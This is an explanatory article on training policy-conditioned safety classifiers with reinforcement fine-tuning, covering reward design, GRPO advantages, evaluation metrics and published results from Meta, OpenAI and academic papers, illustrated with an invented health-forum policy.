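# Reinforcement fine-tuning of safety classifiers on policy-labelling tasks

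## What is a policy-labelling task, and what makes a label consistent?

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of content breaks a set of rules. Online platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on their models' prompts and responses. Many classifiers learn the rules indirectly, from examples that people have labelled. Newer ones are large language models that take the written rules and the content as input and return a label, often with an explanation.

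Reinforcement fine-tuning is one way to train the newer kind of classifier. The model produces several answers to the same case, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. What the classifier learns therefore depends on what the procedure gives high ratings to, and accounts of this training differ on whether that is a correct label, a consistent label or a good explanation. A consistent classifier can still be wrong, although one that is always right is also always consistent.

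### A policy, a post and a label

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, give the task a compact form. The input q joins three texts: an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C. From q the model estimates the probability that C violates P. With two possible labels, y = 1 stands for a violation and y = 0 for no violation, and the quantity of interest is P(y = 1 | q), the probability of a violation given the whole input. A model that reasons before it answers returns the reasoning, the label and the probability that it attached to that label. (Reinforcement learning papers also call the model under training "the policy", which is a separate use of the word.)

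An invented health forum will serve as an example. Its policy has two rules:

> Rule 1. A post violates this policy if it recommends a dose of a prescription medicine.
>
> Rule 2 (exception). A post that only repeats the dose in the medicine's leaflet does not violate this policy.

A member writes:

> The leaflet says one tablet at night. One did nothing for me. Take two.

The correct label for the post, meaning the label that the policy implies, is "violation". Rule 2 protects a post that *only* repeats the leaflet, and this writer names the leaflet and repeats its dose but then recommends a different dose. If the writer had stopped after the first sentence, the correct label would have been "allowed".

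The label depends on what the policy says, not on whether two tablets would hurt anyone or whether the rule is wise. The same post is allowed under another forum's policy, which bans only the sale of medicines. A post therefore has no correct label until somebody says which policy applies, and *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole method on this fact.

Policies in real use are longer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. It advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The output can be just 0 or 1, or a label with the relevant rule numbers and a one- or two-sentence rationale. For the leaflet post, a good longer output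 would give the label "violation", cite Rules 1 and 2, and explain that the post's writer recommends two tablets although the leaflet's dose is one.

### Classifiers with and without the policy

Staff train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples that they have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier isn't given the text of Rule 1 or Rule 2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. On the health forum, it might be trained on several hundred posts containing the word "leaflet", nearly all labelled "allowed", and learn to treat the word as a sign that a post is harmless. That shortcut fails on the post above. Changing the rules is also laborious. If the forum deletes Rule 2, many of the leaflet posts in the training set will have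 the wrong label, and staff must relabel them and retrain the classifier.

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy text each time it labels something. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025, work this way. A forum that drops Rule 2 only has to delete it from the prompt. Chakrabarti and colleagues sort existing systems partly by this feature. Google's ShieldGemma, Ai2's WildGuard and OpenAI's older moderation service apply policies that their developers fixed in advance, while gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and a research model called STAND-Guard take the policy as part of the prompt. OpenAI reports that classifiers of the older kind can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when trained on tens of thousands of good labels.

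A large language model could label many posts without using the policy in its input, because it has already learned roughly what platforms tend to forbid. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed their training data to make this strategy fail. For each of seven areas, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions of it. In some areas they also made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same posts then appear with opposite labels under different versions, so a model that ignores the policy must get many of them wrong.

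Their classifier, also called CoPE, outputs a single 0 or 1 with no explanation. They trained it on fixed answers, without reinforcement, so its results are evidence about how a model can learn to follow a policy text, but not about training with rewards.

### Expert labels and two ways to train on them

Training and testing a classifier both require expert labels, which developers treat as correct. These labels usually come from trained human reviewers and are slow to produce. In the process Liu and colleagues at Meta describe, policy makers first label a few hundred representative cases to set the standard. Policy teams then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Those labels often need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes months and raises the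 labelling cost at least tenfold.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses these labels directly. Developers show the model a policy, a post and the answer it should give, and adjust its parameters until it tends to reproduce that answer. If they want explanations as well as labels, a person or another model has to write the explanations first.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates the answers it is trained on. Suppose developers sample eight answers to the leaflet post. Each answer, called a rollout, contains some reasoning and a final label. Five rollouts end in "allowed" and three in "violation", which is the expert label. The simplest reward gives 1 to a rollout whose label matches the expert label and 0 to any other, so the three "violation" rollouts get 1. A training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make those three more likely and the other five less likely. Liu and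 colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same input.

In this simple setup, nobody writes or checks an explanation. Training makes the reasoning in the three successful rollouts more likely because of the label each one ends with. If one of them reached "violation" by wrongly claiming that the forum bans all talk of medicines, training would reinforce that claim along with the sound reasoning in the other two.

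Training a labeller differs from training an assistant to obey a policy, because a labeller has to be right about somebody else's text, while an assistant has to behave well itself. One example of assistant training is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, where its chat models learn to reason over safety policies. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes another, in which a fixed model grades an assistant's refusals and replies against short rules.

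### Precision, recall and the threshold

The most obvious test of a classifier, counting how often its label matches the expert label, overrates a bad classifier when violations are rare. If experts label 20 of 100 forum posts as violations, a classifier that never flags anything still agrees with them on 80.

For this reason most studies report two other figures. Suppose a classifier flags 16 of the 100 posts and is right about 12.

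- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are violations: 12 of 16, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to about 67%. It lies close to the lower of the two when they are far apart.

The harassment test by Chakrabarti and colleagues shows why one figure is not enough to judge a classifier. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, so every post it flagged was a violation, but it missed about five in six violations. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, had a recall of 87% and a precision of 35%, so about two in three of its flags were false. Their F1 scores were 30% and 50%. Which model is less bad depends on whether missed violations or false accusations are worse for the forum.

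If a classifier gives a probability, the forum can set a threshold and flag a post when the probability of a violation reaches it. Raising the threshold leaves fewer flags, but usually a larger share of them are correct. If the classifier above flags 10 posts at a higher threshold and is right about 9, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Recall at 90% precision (R@P90 in papers) is the highest recall at any threshold where precision is at least 90%. It suits a platform that has decided what share of its removals can be wrong and wants to know what share of violations it will catch.

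R@P90 depends on the probabilities as well as the labels, and a reasoning model's probabilities can be poor. Such a model has usually stated its conclusion in its reasoning before it writes the label, so Liu and colleagues found probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, with few in between for a threshold to separate. On one task, they asked the model to make a first decision, answer some narrower questions and then decide again. This raised R@P90 from 0.05 to 0.59 for the same model. The area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which covers every threshold, rose much less, from 0.77 to 0.89. A large gain in R@P90 can therefore come from better-spread probabilities, with a smaller change in how well the model tells violations from other posts.

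### What OpenAI said it rewarded

OpenAI described reinforcement fine-tuning on policy-labelling tasks when it announced gpt-oss-safeguard. The released models use an approach from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks the output of products such as the video generator Sora 2 against policies that the company can revise without retraining. OpenAI says that it began work on the tool with this kind of training and rewarded the model for "mirroring correct judgments from human experts". It says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment.

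Help Net Security's news report on the release, *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, describes the training differently from OpenAI, as "rewarding consistent judgments and teaching the model to explain them". It replaces "correct" with "consistent" and omits the human experts. OpenAI presented the reasoning as something the model learned from being rewarded for its judgments, whereas the news report seems to present explanation as a second thing that the trainers set out to teach.

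On the health forum, OpenAI's description and the journalist's paraphrase would produce different classifiers. Suppose the model labels the leaflet post "allowed" every time. Under OpenAI's description, it gets no reward because the experts' label is "violation", and training makes that answer less likely. Under a literal reading of the paraphrase, each "allowed" gets full reward because it matches the previous one, so training reinforces the mistake. The journalist may well have meant "consistent with the experts" but did not write that, and a developer who built a reward from the paraphrase could leave out the experts' labels.

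OpenAI does not say that it rewarded explanations, and neither its announcement nor the technical report released the same day gives a reward function. Its wording is consistent with two training setups. The reward may have depended only on the label, with the reasoning improving because careful reading of a policy leads to the correct label more often than careless reading does. Or a judge may have scored the reasoning as well.

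OpenAI says in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that it put no direct optimization pressure on either model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the label. This is strong evidence that the two released models were not rewarded for their reasoning text, but it doesn't settle whether Safety Reasoner was, because that is a separate model whose training the report does not describe. OpenAI also cautions that the unrestricted reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt, so a reader may find a rule in it that the forum never wrote.

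The phrase "correct judgments from human experts" is also ambiguous. It could mean that whatever the experts decided counted as correct, or that OpenAI kept only the expert decisions that passed a further check, similar to Meta's rounds of review. On the first reading, the model would be rewarded for repeating the experts' mistakes.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

"Consistent judgments" can refer to at least four properties, each with its own test. The classifier can have all four and still wrongly label the leaflet post "allowed".

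| Meaning | What has to match | How "allowed" can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | The classifier's label and the expert label | The reviewers overlooked the word "only" as well |
| Repeat consistency | The labels from several runs on the same input | Every run ends in "allowed" |
| Wording invariance | The labels before and after a rewording that keeps the meaning | The label is still "allowed" when Rule 2 comes before Rule 1 |
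| Reasoning-label consistency | The explanation and the label that follows it | The explanation is that the writer quotes the leaflet, so Rule 2 applies |

Agreement with experts is the closest thing to correctness, but how close depends on the policy. If two careful reviewers often disagree about what a rule implies, matching one of them is weak evidence that a label is correct. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore require policies on which people working independently agree with one another at an F1 of at least 0.9. They automated much of the checking. A language model reworded each policy, an automated tool labelled the same posts under both versions, and they revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed at an F1 above 0.9. Staff then examined only the posts on which the labels differed. This saved a lot of human labour, but an error that the tool made under both wordings could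 enter the training data as ground truth without anyone having looked at it.

Repeat consistency is easy to measure because it requires no experts. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same input can produce different labels. One common measure is the share of pairs of runs that give the same label. If a classifier wrongly labels the leaflet post "allowed" in all ten runs, all 45 pairs match. If another classifier gives the correct label, "violation", in seven runs and "allowed" in three, only 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. The second classifier scores much lower on this measure even though it is right more often.

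Some published figures for consistency mix repeat consistency with expert agreement. Liu and colleagues report maj@N, the probability that at least half of N rollouts are correct, and describe it as capturing consistency. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for a single rollout and from 0.77 to 0.83 for 32. Those are gains in correctness, and for a single rollout maj@N is the share of correct answers. A model that repeats the same wrong label 32 times fails under maj@N, although its repeat consistency is perfect.

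A test of wording invariance requires rewordings that preserve the policy's meaning and a way to separate their effect from ordinary variation between runs. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked language models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions complied with a safety policy, then changed only the policy. Some rewrites altered the sentence structure, some replaced a phrase such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and some moved the exceptions from the middle of the text into a section at the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite matched the original in force, scope, exceptions and three further respects. The researchers also ran each unchanged prompt three times to measure how often its labels differed between runs, and subtracted that rate from the rate at which labels changed after a rewrite.

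The four low-cost commercial models in the main experiment changed up to 9.1% of their verdicts beyond that baseline. For three of the four, moving the exceptions had the largest effect. In the forum policy, this change would put Rule 2 ahead of Rule 1. Under rewrites that preserved the meaning, between 18% and 43% of the reversals were on cases that were clear according to the human labels. These were general-purpose models with a policy in the prompt, and they judged agents' actions rather than forum posts, so the percentages may not apply to a classifier that has had reinforcement fine-tuning. Subtracting the baseline still matters for such a classifier, because otherwise a tester would blame the wording for changes that a plain rerun also produces.

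A classifier that ignores the policy easily passes the rewording test. Weng and colleagues therefore added a test in which the label should change. They replaced strict policies with lenient ones that covered the same risks, and 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, as they should. The forum could run a similar check by deleting Rule 2 and submitting a post that says "The leaflet gives one tablet at night, so take one." Without the exception in Rule 2, the correct label changes from "allowed" to "violation". A classifier that has only learned to allow any post that mentions a leaflet will still output "allowed".

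A single answer has reasoning-label consistency when its explanation supports its label. A tester can check this by hiding the label and asking a reader which label the explanation supports. The explanation in the table passes because a reader who learns that the writer quotes the leaflet and that Rule 2 applies will expect "allowed". An explanation that misquotes Rule 2 as permitting any post that mentions a leaflet would also pass. An answer can fail the test even when its label is right. It also fails if the classifier reasons that Rule 2 covers the post but outputs "violation". The forum then removes a permitted post, and a member who appeals receives an explanation of why it should have stayed up.

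## How does reinforcement fine-tuning teach a model to label against a policy?

OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the method as a repeated cycle of sample, grade and update. (OpenAI is winding down its reinforcement fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users.) The model learns what a policy implies only from the scores of its own attempts.

### One training step

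For the leaflet post on the health forum, a single step runs as follows:

1. A program joins the instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt.
2. The model answers the prompt eight times. The reasoning varies between rollouts, and the labels may vary too.
3. The program finds the label in each rollout. The instruction asks for it in a fixed place, such as a named field, which makes this easy.
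4. The program compares each label with the expert label, "violation", and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. It converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number that shows how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group.
6. The training step adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

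The first step determines whether the model practises reading a policy. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt, for reviewing a social media account, contains the account's details and recent posts and takes the model through the policies one at a time, asking for an answer on each before the conclusion. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, a model answers customers' questions about a fictional company's security policy. The training examples contain only the questions, but the policy text appears in the instructions for the model that grades the explanations. A model trained on these examples could learn what this one policy implies, but it would need retraining whenever the company changed the policy.

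### Advantages for eight rollouts

GRPO, the algorithm in most of this work, computes the advantage of rollout i from its reward Rᵢ:

> Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the rewards spread around the mean), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that, after some training, five of the eight rollouts for the leaflet post end in "violation" and three in "allowed". The rewards are five 1s and three 0s. Their mean is 5/8 = 0.625, and their standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. The same calculation for other groups gives the following values:

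| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer result in a group always has the larger advantage in magnitude. A single correct rollout among seven wrong ones is therefore reinforced more strongly than each correct rollout in a group with seven correct and one wrong.

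The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a rollout's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, and changes the parameters to increase the result. As *SmartThinker* (2026) explains, a positive advantage therefore tends to raise the rollout's likelihood and a negative one to lower it. A clipping rule removes the gain from changing the ratio beyond a set limit, for example 20%, so that one group cannot change the model too much. Many versions also subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement.

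If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. The top and bottom rows of the table show these two cases. A model that labels the leaflet post "allowed" in every rollout will keep doing so unless training on other posts changes how it applies Rule 2. OpenAI's guide therefore says the method is useless for a model that always gets the minimum or maximum score.

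A wrong expert label reverses the sign of every rollout's advantage. If a reviewer had mistakenly marked the leaflet post "allowed", the five "violation" rollouts would each have an advantage of −0.77 and the three "allowed" rollouts +1.29. The training step would be the same size as before, but it would push the model towards labelling the post "allowed".

A model can also get a label right by guessing. With two possible labels, random guesses are right half the time. The guide recommends making guesses less likely to succeed, for example by splitting a class into subclasses.

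### Rewards for the category and the format

In policy labelling, the subclasses can be the policy's rules. Suppose the forum adds a Rule 3 against offering medicines for sale. In one rollout, the model could then label the leaflet post "violation" because it misreads "Take two" as a sales offer. A reward based only on the label would give this rollout full marks. A category reward also depends on whether the rollout cites the correct rule, which here is Rule 1.

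The model receives a format reward when its output has the required structure, usually the reasoning followed by the answer in a marked place. Without that structure, the scoring program may fail to find the label.

Two groups of researchers combine these parts differently. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, add a format reward to a label reward and count the label only if the format is right:

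> reward = α × format + (1 − α) × label

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, multiply instead:

> reward = format × (0.55 × label + 0.45 × category)

The label and category scores in both formulas are either 1 or 0. The format score in GSPR is 1 if the output has the right parts in the right order, stays in one language and avoids heavy repetition. It drops to 0.5 if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as its reasoning, which discourages rambling after the reasoning. The table applies both formulas to the leaflet post, with α set to 0.2 for illustration.

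| Rollout | RSafe formula | GSPR formula |
|---|---|---|
| "Violation" under Rule 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Violation" under Rule 3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| "Violation" under Rule 1, with long text after the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Allowed", no rule broken | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Allowed", but names Rule 1 as broken | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| "Violation" under Rule 1, in the wrong format | 0 | 0 |

With the format reward added, a wrong label can still earn a reward for being correctly formatted. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on partial credit in GRPO, points out that a failed rollout then gets a positive advantage whenever it beats the average of a low-scoring group, which often happens early in training. If seven rollouts have a broken format and earn 0, while the eighth is correctly formatted but wrong and earns 0.2, the standard GRPO formula gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer.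 Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantage is only 0.175, compared with 0.875 for a lone correct rollout.

Multiplying avoids this problem because good formatting alone gets no reward. The GSPR formula also has a flaw, since it gives 0.45 to an answer that contradicts itself (fifth row of the table). *MedGuardBench* (2026), which trains classifiers to check medication advice against a patient's profile, mostly fixes this flaw. Its reward function cuts the category reward to a quarter when the verdict is wrong, and applies a further penalty when the verdict doesn't match the named risks.

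### Training on many policies at once

A model trained with the same policy in every prompt can learn to label content without using the policy. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the policy. They combined six public datasets with 19 lists of rules, 167 rules in total, including human resources rules from technology companies and rules for education. Each training prompt contains only a sample of the rules from the relevant list, always including the rule that the content breaks. Some prompts also offer "others" as a category.

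Because of the sampling, the model must read the list to name the right category. It has less reason to read the list before choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", because the broken rule is always on the list and the expert label never changes. In CoPE's training data, the same post has opposite labels under different versions of a policy, so the model must read the policy to choose the right label.

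Before reinforcement fine-tuning, Li and colleagues gave the model a *cold start*, a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They showed Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash the correct label and category and asked it to write an explanation that goes through the rules one by one. After they removed faulty outputs, 1,383 examples remained. These examples teach the model the expected layout and the habit of checking each rule. However, because Gemini already had the answer when it wrote them, they show how to justify a label but may not show how to find one.

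The reinforcement stage then sampled five rollouts per prompt. The table below shows results for two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged over four test sets that use familiar rules. Each cell gives label accuracy, then category accuracy.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% / 42.0% | 83.9% / 72.1% |
| Cold start only | 81.9% / 68.4% | 82.7% / 69.8% |
| RSafe's rewards with GSPR's varied policies, no cold start | 85.5% / 67.3% | 84.4% / 66.0% |
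| GSPR's rewards, no cold start | 82.3% / 54.1% | 84.1% / 74.0% |
| Cold start, then GSPR's rewards | 85.7% / 78.3% | 86.4% / 77.9% |

The full recipe gave the best results for both models, but it helped mostly with naming the rule. On Qwen2.5, rewarding only the label and the format raised label accuracy almost as much as the full recipe did. The category reward also depended on the cold start. Without a cold start, the Qwen2.5 model trained on GSPR's rewards was worse at both labels and categories than the one trained on RSafe's simpler rewards. The two sets of rewards also differ in their format reward, so the category reward may not be the only cause.

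The varied prompts seem to improve category accuracy a lot. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with RSafe's rewards and fixed list of rules, accuracy was 30.2%. It was 67.3% when they used the same rewards with the varied prompts, which also ask for a category.

On four further test sets with rules that were not in the training data, the full recipe raised Qwen2.5's label accuracy from 86.9% to 92.8%. Qwen3's accuracy rose only from 92.7% to 93.1%, because this training has less room to improve the labels of a model that already applies policies well.

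The format reward reduced language mixing, but a cold start on a few examples of good output reduced it more. After training with RSafe's rewards and the varied prompts, 32% of Qwen3's outputs mixed English and Chinese. After training with GSPR's rewards, which require a single language, 16% did. Adding the cold start lowered the figure to 0.04%.

### What the simplest recipe achieves

RSafe tests reinforcement fine-tuning with only a label reward and a format reward, without a cold start. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 public examples with a prompt that lists 18 categories of harm. They compared the trained model with the original, using the same prompt for both.

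The gains were largest when the model judged another model's response. F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the SafeRLHF test set, from 0.72 to 0.83 on BeaverTails and from 0.37 to 0.82 on XSTest. The gains were smaller when it judged users' prompts, with F1 rising only from 0.758 to 0.764 on OpenAI's moderation test set. The training examples came from the training sets of the same six benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from learning how those benchmarks' annotators label.

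WildGuardTest, a benchmark absent from the training data, is a harder check. RSafe scored an F1 of 0.77 there with its own list of categories and 0.82 when the researchers put the benchmark's list into the prompt. The gain required no training, which suggests that the model uses the policy text to some extent. These comparisons do not show whether supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples would have worked as well.

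### Rewards that depend on confidence

A reward of 1 or 0 does not reflect how much probability the model gave to its label. *BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) proposes a reward that depends on this probability. The method is intended for noisy data, in which some expert labels are wrong. It builds on PPO, an older algorithm that trains an additional component to predict the reward for each input. PPO uses this prediction where GRPO uses the group mean. The model outputs a label with no reasoning.

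According to their description, confident correct answers should earn the most, and wrong or uncertain answers should lose. Their printed formula does something else:

> reward = κ × s × log(p)

Here κ sets the scale, s is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one, and p is the probability the model gave to the label it chose. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, a correct label with p = 0.9 receives a reward of −0.11, while a wrong label with the same confidence receives +0.11. Making κ negative gives correct labels the higher reward, but then a low-confidence correct label receives more than a high-confidence one. The code may differ from the formula, but a developer should not copy the formula from the paper.

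The reported results are also hard to interpret. With BinaryPPO, both models reached 99% accuracy on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but with supervised fine-tuning they reached 43% at most. On most of the eight datasets, the supervised models scored close to 50%, which is about as accurate as guessing and hardly different from their scores before training. Supervised fine-tuning normally does much better than that on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the baseline was probably faulty. The BinaryPPO objective also includes a supervised term that uses the correct labels directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reward.

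When Pandey and Jin trained on one moderation dataset and tested on another, accuracy was between 53.5% and 62.3%. They did not add wrong labels to a clean dataset to test how such labels affect the method. There is reason to doubt that the method would help with wrong labels, because when the expert label is wrong, a confident, correct answer gets the largest penalty, just as a confident mistake would if the label were right.

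### Missed violations and false alarms

The simple label reward also penalizes both types of error equally, but the forum may consider one worse than the other. If it would accept four wrongly removed posts to stop one dangerous dose recommendation, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The forum should then flag a post whenever the probability of a violation is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

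Penalising misses more than false alarms is one way to build this preference into training. *SA-DRL* (2026), a study of software that detects ransomware, uses a penalty of 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. With GRPO, however, the difference between the penalties can cancel out, because all eight rollouts in a group concern the same post, which has one expert label. Every error in the group is therefore a miss if the label is "violation" or a false alarm if it is "allowed", so all the errors get the same penalty.

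Suppose a correct label gets a reward of 1 and a miss gets −2. With five correct rollouts for the leaflet post, the mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 1.45. The advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. A reward of −0.5 for a false alarm also gives these advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between the penalties.

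The difference remains if the trainer skips the division, as Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. A miss in the same group then has an advantage of −1.88, and each false alarm in a matching group has −0.94. *MedGuardBench* keeps the difference by instead dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which mixes safe and unsafe cases. Its reward penalizes missed unsafe cases most heavily. The classifiers trained with it had the highest recall on unsafe cases among the methods compared, but a different training method had the highest overall accuracy. One would expect this result from such a penalty, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

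The forum can also keep the reward symmetric and set the threshold after training. Liu and colleagues choose theirs on a separate set of labelled cases to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. A threshold is easier to change than a trained model, but it depends on the model producing well-spread probabilities, which a reasoning model may not do.

### Meta's comparison with supervised fine-tuning

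Liu and colleagues at Meta published the largest set of experiments on this kind of training in December 2025. They used GRPO on three classification tasks from Meta's own products, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, and in some experiments with Qwen3-8B. Their reward always included label accuracy and format, and some versions added the length and quality of the reasoning. They left out the KL penalty because the models did consistently better without it, which they attribute to freer exploration of different answers.

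The main finding is that models trained directly with reinforcement fine-tuning on a few hundred expert-labelled examples often matched or beat models that had supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The reinforcement set had 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. A few thousand good labels take months to produce at Meta, so needing only a few hundred would let a new policy have its own classifier sooner.

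Reinforcement fine-tuning raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points when it followed supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but added little when it followed supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The researchers suggest that heavy supervised training fixes the model's behaviour, leaving its rollouts too similar to learn from. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports a related problem in a classifier trained in the same two stages. When the harmless examples used for reinforcement resembled those from the supervised stage, the classifier earned almost perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on harmless content in testing.

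The comparison with supervised fine-tuning may favour reinforcement fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues describe the reinforcement examples as high-quality and sampled in the same way as the cases that set their standard for correct labels, but they do not describe the much larger supervised sets this way. If the supervised sets contained more labelling errors or a different mix of posts, part of reinforcement fine-tuning's advantage would come from the data.

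Zhao, Shen and Pan, in *Trustworthiness-as-Reward*, found the opposite order on a different task, assigning topics to medical abstracts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 11,000 examples reached an F1 of 0.64 with reinforcement alone, 0.80 with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.82 with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement. Adding a reward for answering intermediate questions correctly raised the last score to 0.83. The abstract reports a gain of about 0.15 over supervised fine-tuning without reasoning, but the tables show 0.015. The untrained model scored 0.34 and hardly ever followed the reasoning steps in its instructions, and reinforcement alone did not teach it to follow them.

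These results are compatible if the benefit depends on the model's initial ability. Reinforcement can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. A model that understands the task but applies the policy unreliably may need a few hundred examples, while one that cannot follow the instructions needs demonstrations first. This explanation fits GSPR's results on Qwen2.5, where the category reward worked only after a cold start.

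Liu and colleagues also describe reinforcement as mainly helping the model select answers it could already give. They propose measuring the possible improvement with pass@N, the probability that at least one of N rollouts is correct. If a model is right 72% of the time on one attempt but has a pass@N of 95%, better selection could gain at most 23 percentage points. This limit is not very informative for a task with two labels, because a model that guesses at random has a pass@8 of 99.6%.

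### Group size and batch size

Larger groups produced better classifiers up to a point. Liu and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt and report these scores:

| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 score | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 score | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The researchers attribute the gains to the more reliable comparisons that a large group allows. Large groups also waste fewer prompts. If a model labels a post correctly 95% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance of containing no errors, in which case the model learns nothing from it. For a group of 64, the chance is about 4%. Larger groups take more compute, though, especially if a second model has to judge the reasoning in every rollout.

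Batch size, the number of samples that contribute to one update, had an even larger effect. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048 or 4,096. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 1,024. They do not say whether they held the batch size constant while changing the number of rollouts, so the two experiments may partly measure the same effect. Part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.81 may also come from better-spread probabilities rather than better labels.

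They found a similar pattern for the total amount of text processed in training. Performance was poor at 0.6 to 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), rose sharply at 2.4 billion and then levelled off. They call these curves sigmoid-like, meaning S-shaped. Each curve has only four or five points, so the levelling off is clearer than the exact shape. It may also begin at a different point for other tasks.

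### Choosing examples on which the model disagrees with itself

Since groups with identical rewards teach nothing, a trainer can save effort by finding the posts that produce mixed groups. Liu and colleagues call their method *disagreement filtering*. Before training, they had Qwen3-8B label each Task 1 example six times, twice at each of three levels of randomness. They called an example easy if all six labels were correct, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the labels differed. They then trained on different subsets:

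| Training examples | Number | F1 | PRAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked about as well as training on all 677. The difference in F1 is well within the reported uncertainty, so the smaller set was not clearly better. Training on only the easy examples worked worst, as expected from the advantage formula, because most of their groups contain no errors to learn from.

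Hard examples should also teach little, and some may be hard only because the expert label is wrong. If one rollout in eight matches the wrong label, it gets the largest advantage in the group, so training reinforces the error. Liu and colleagues write that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but in their table both scores fell by 0.01 when they removed only the hard examples.

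The counts do not add up either. The paper lists 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples, which add up to 703, not the stated total of 677. The disagreement and easy examples add up to 627, but the table gives 601. Both totals would be right if there were 540 easy examples, so the figure of 566 may be the mistake.

The paper also claims that filtering makes reinforcement fine-tuning 100 times as data-efficient as supervised fine-tuning. The reduction from 677 examples to 61 accounts for a factor of 11, and the rest comes from a separate comparison with supervised models. Combining results across the paper's experiments is risky because Qwen3-8B has an F1 of 0.87 on Task 1 here but between 0.49 and 0.61 in the reward design experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

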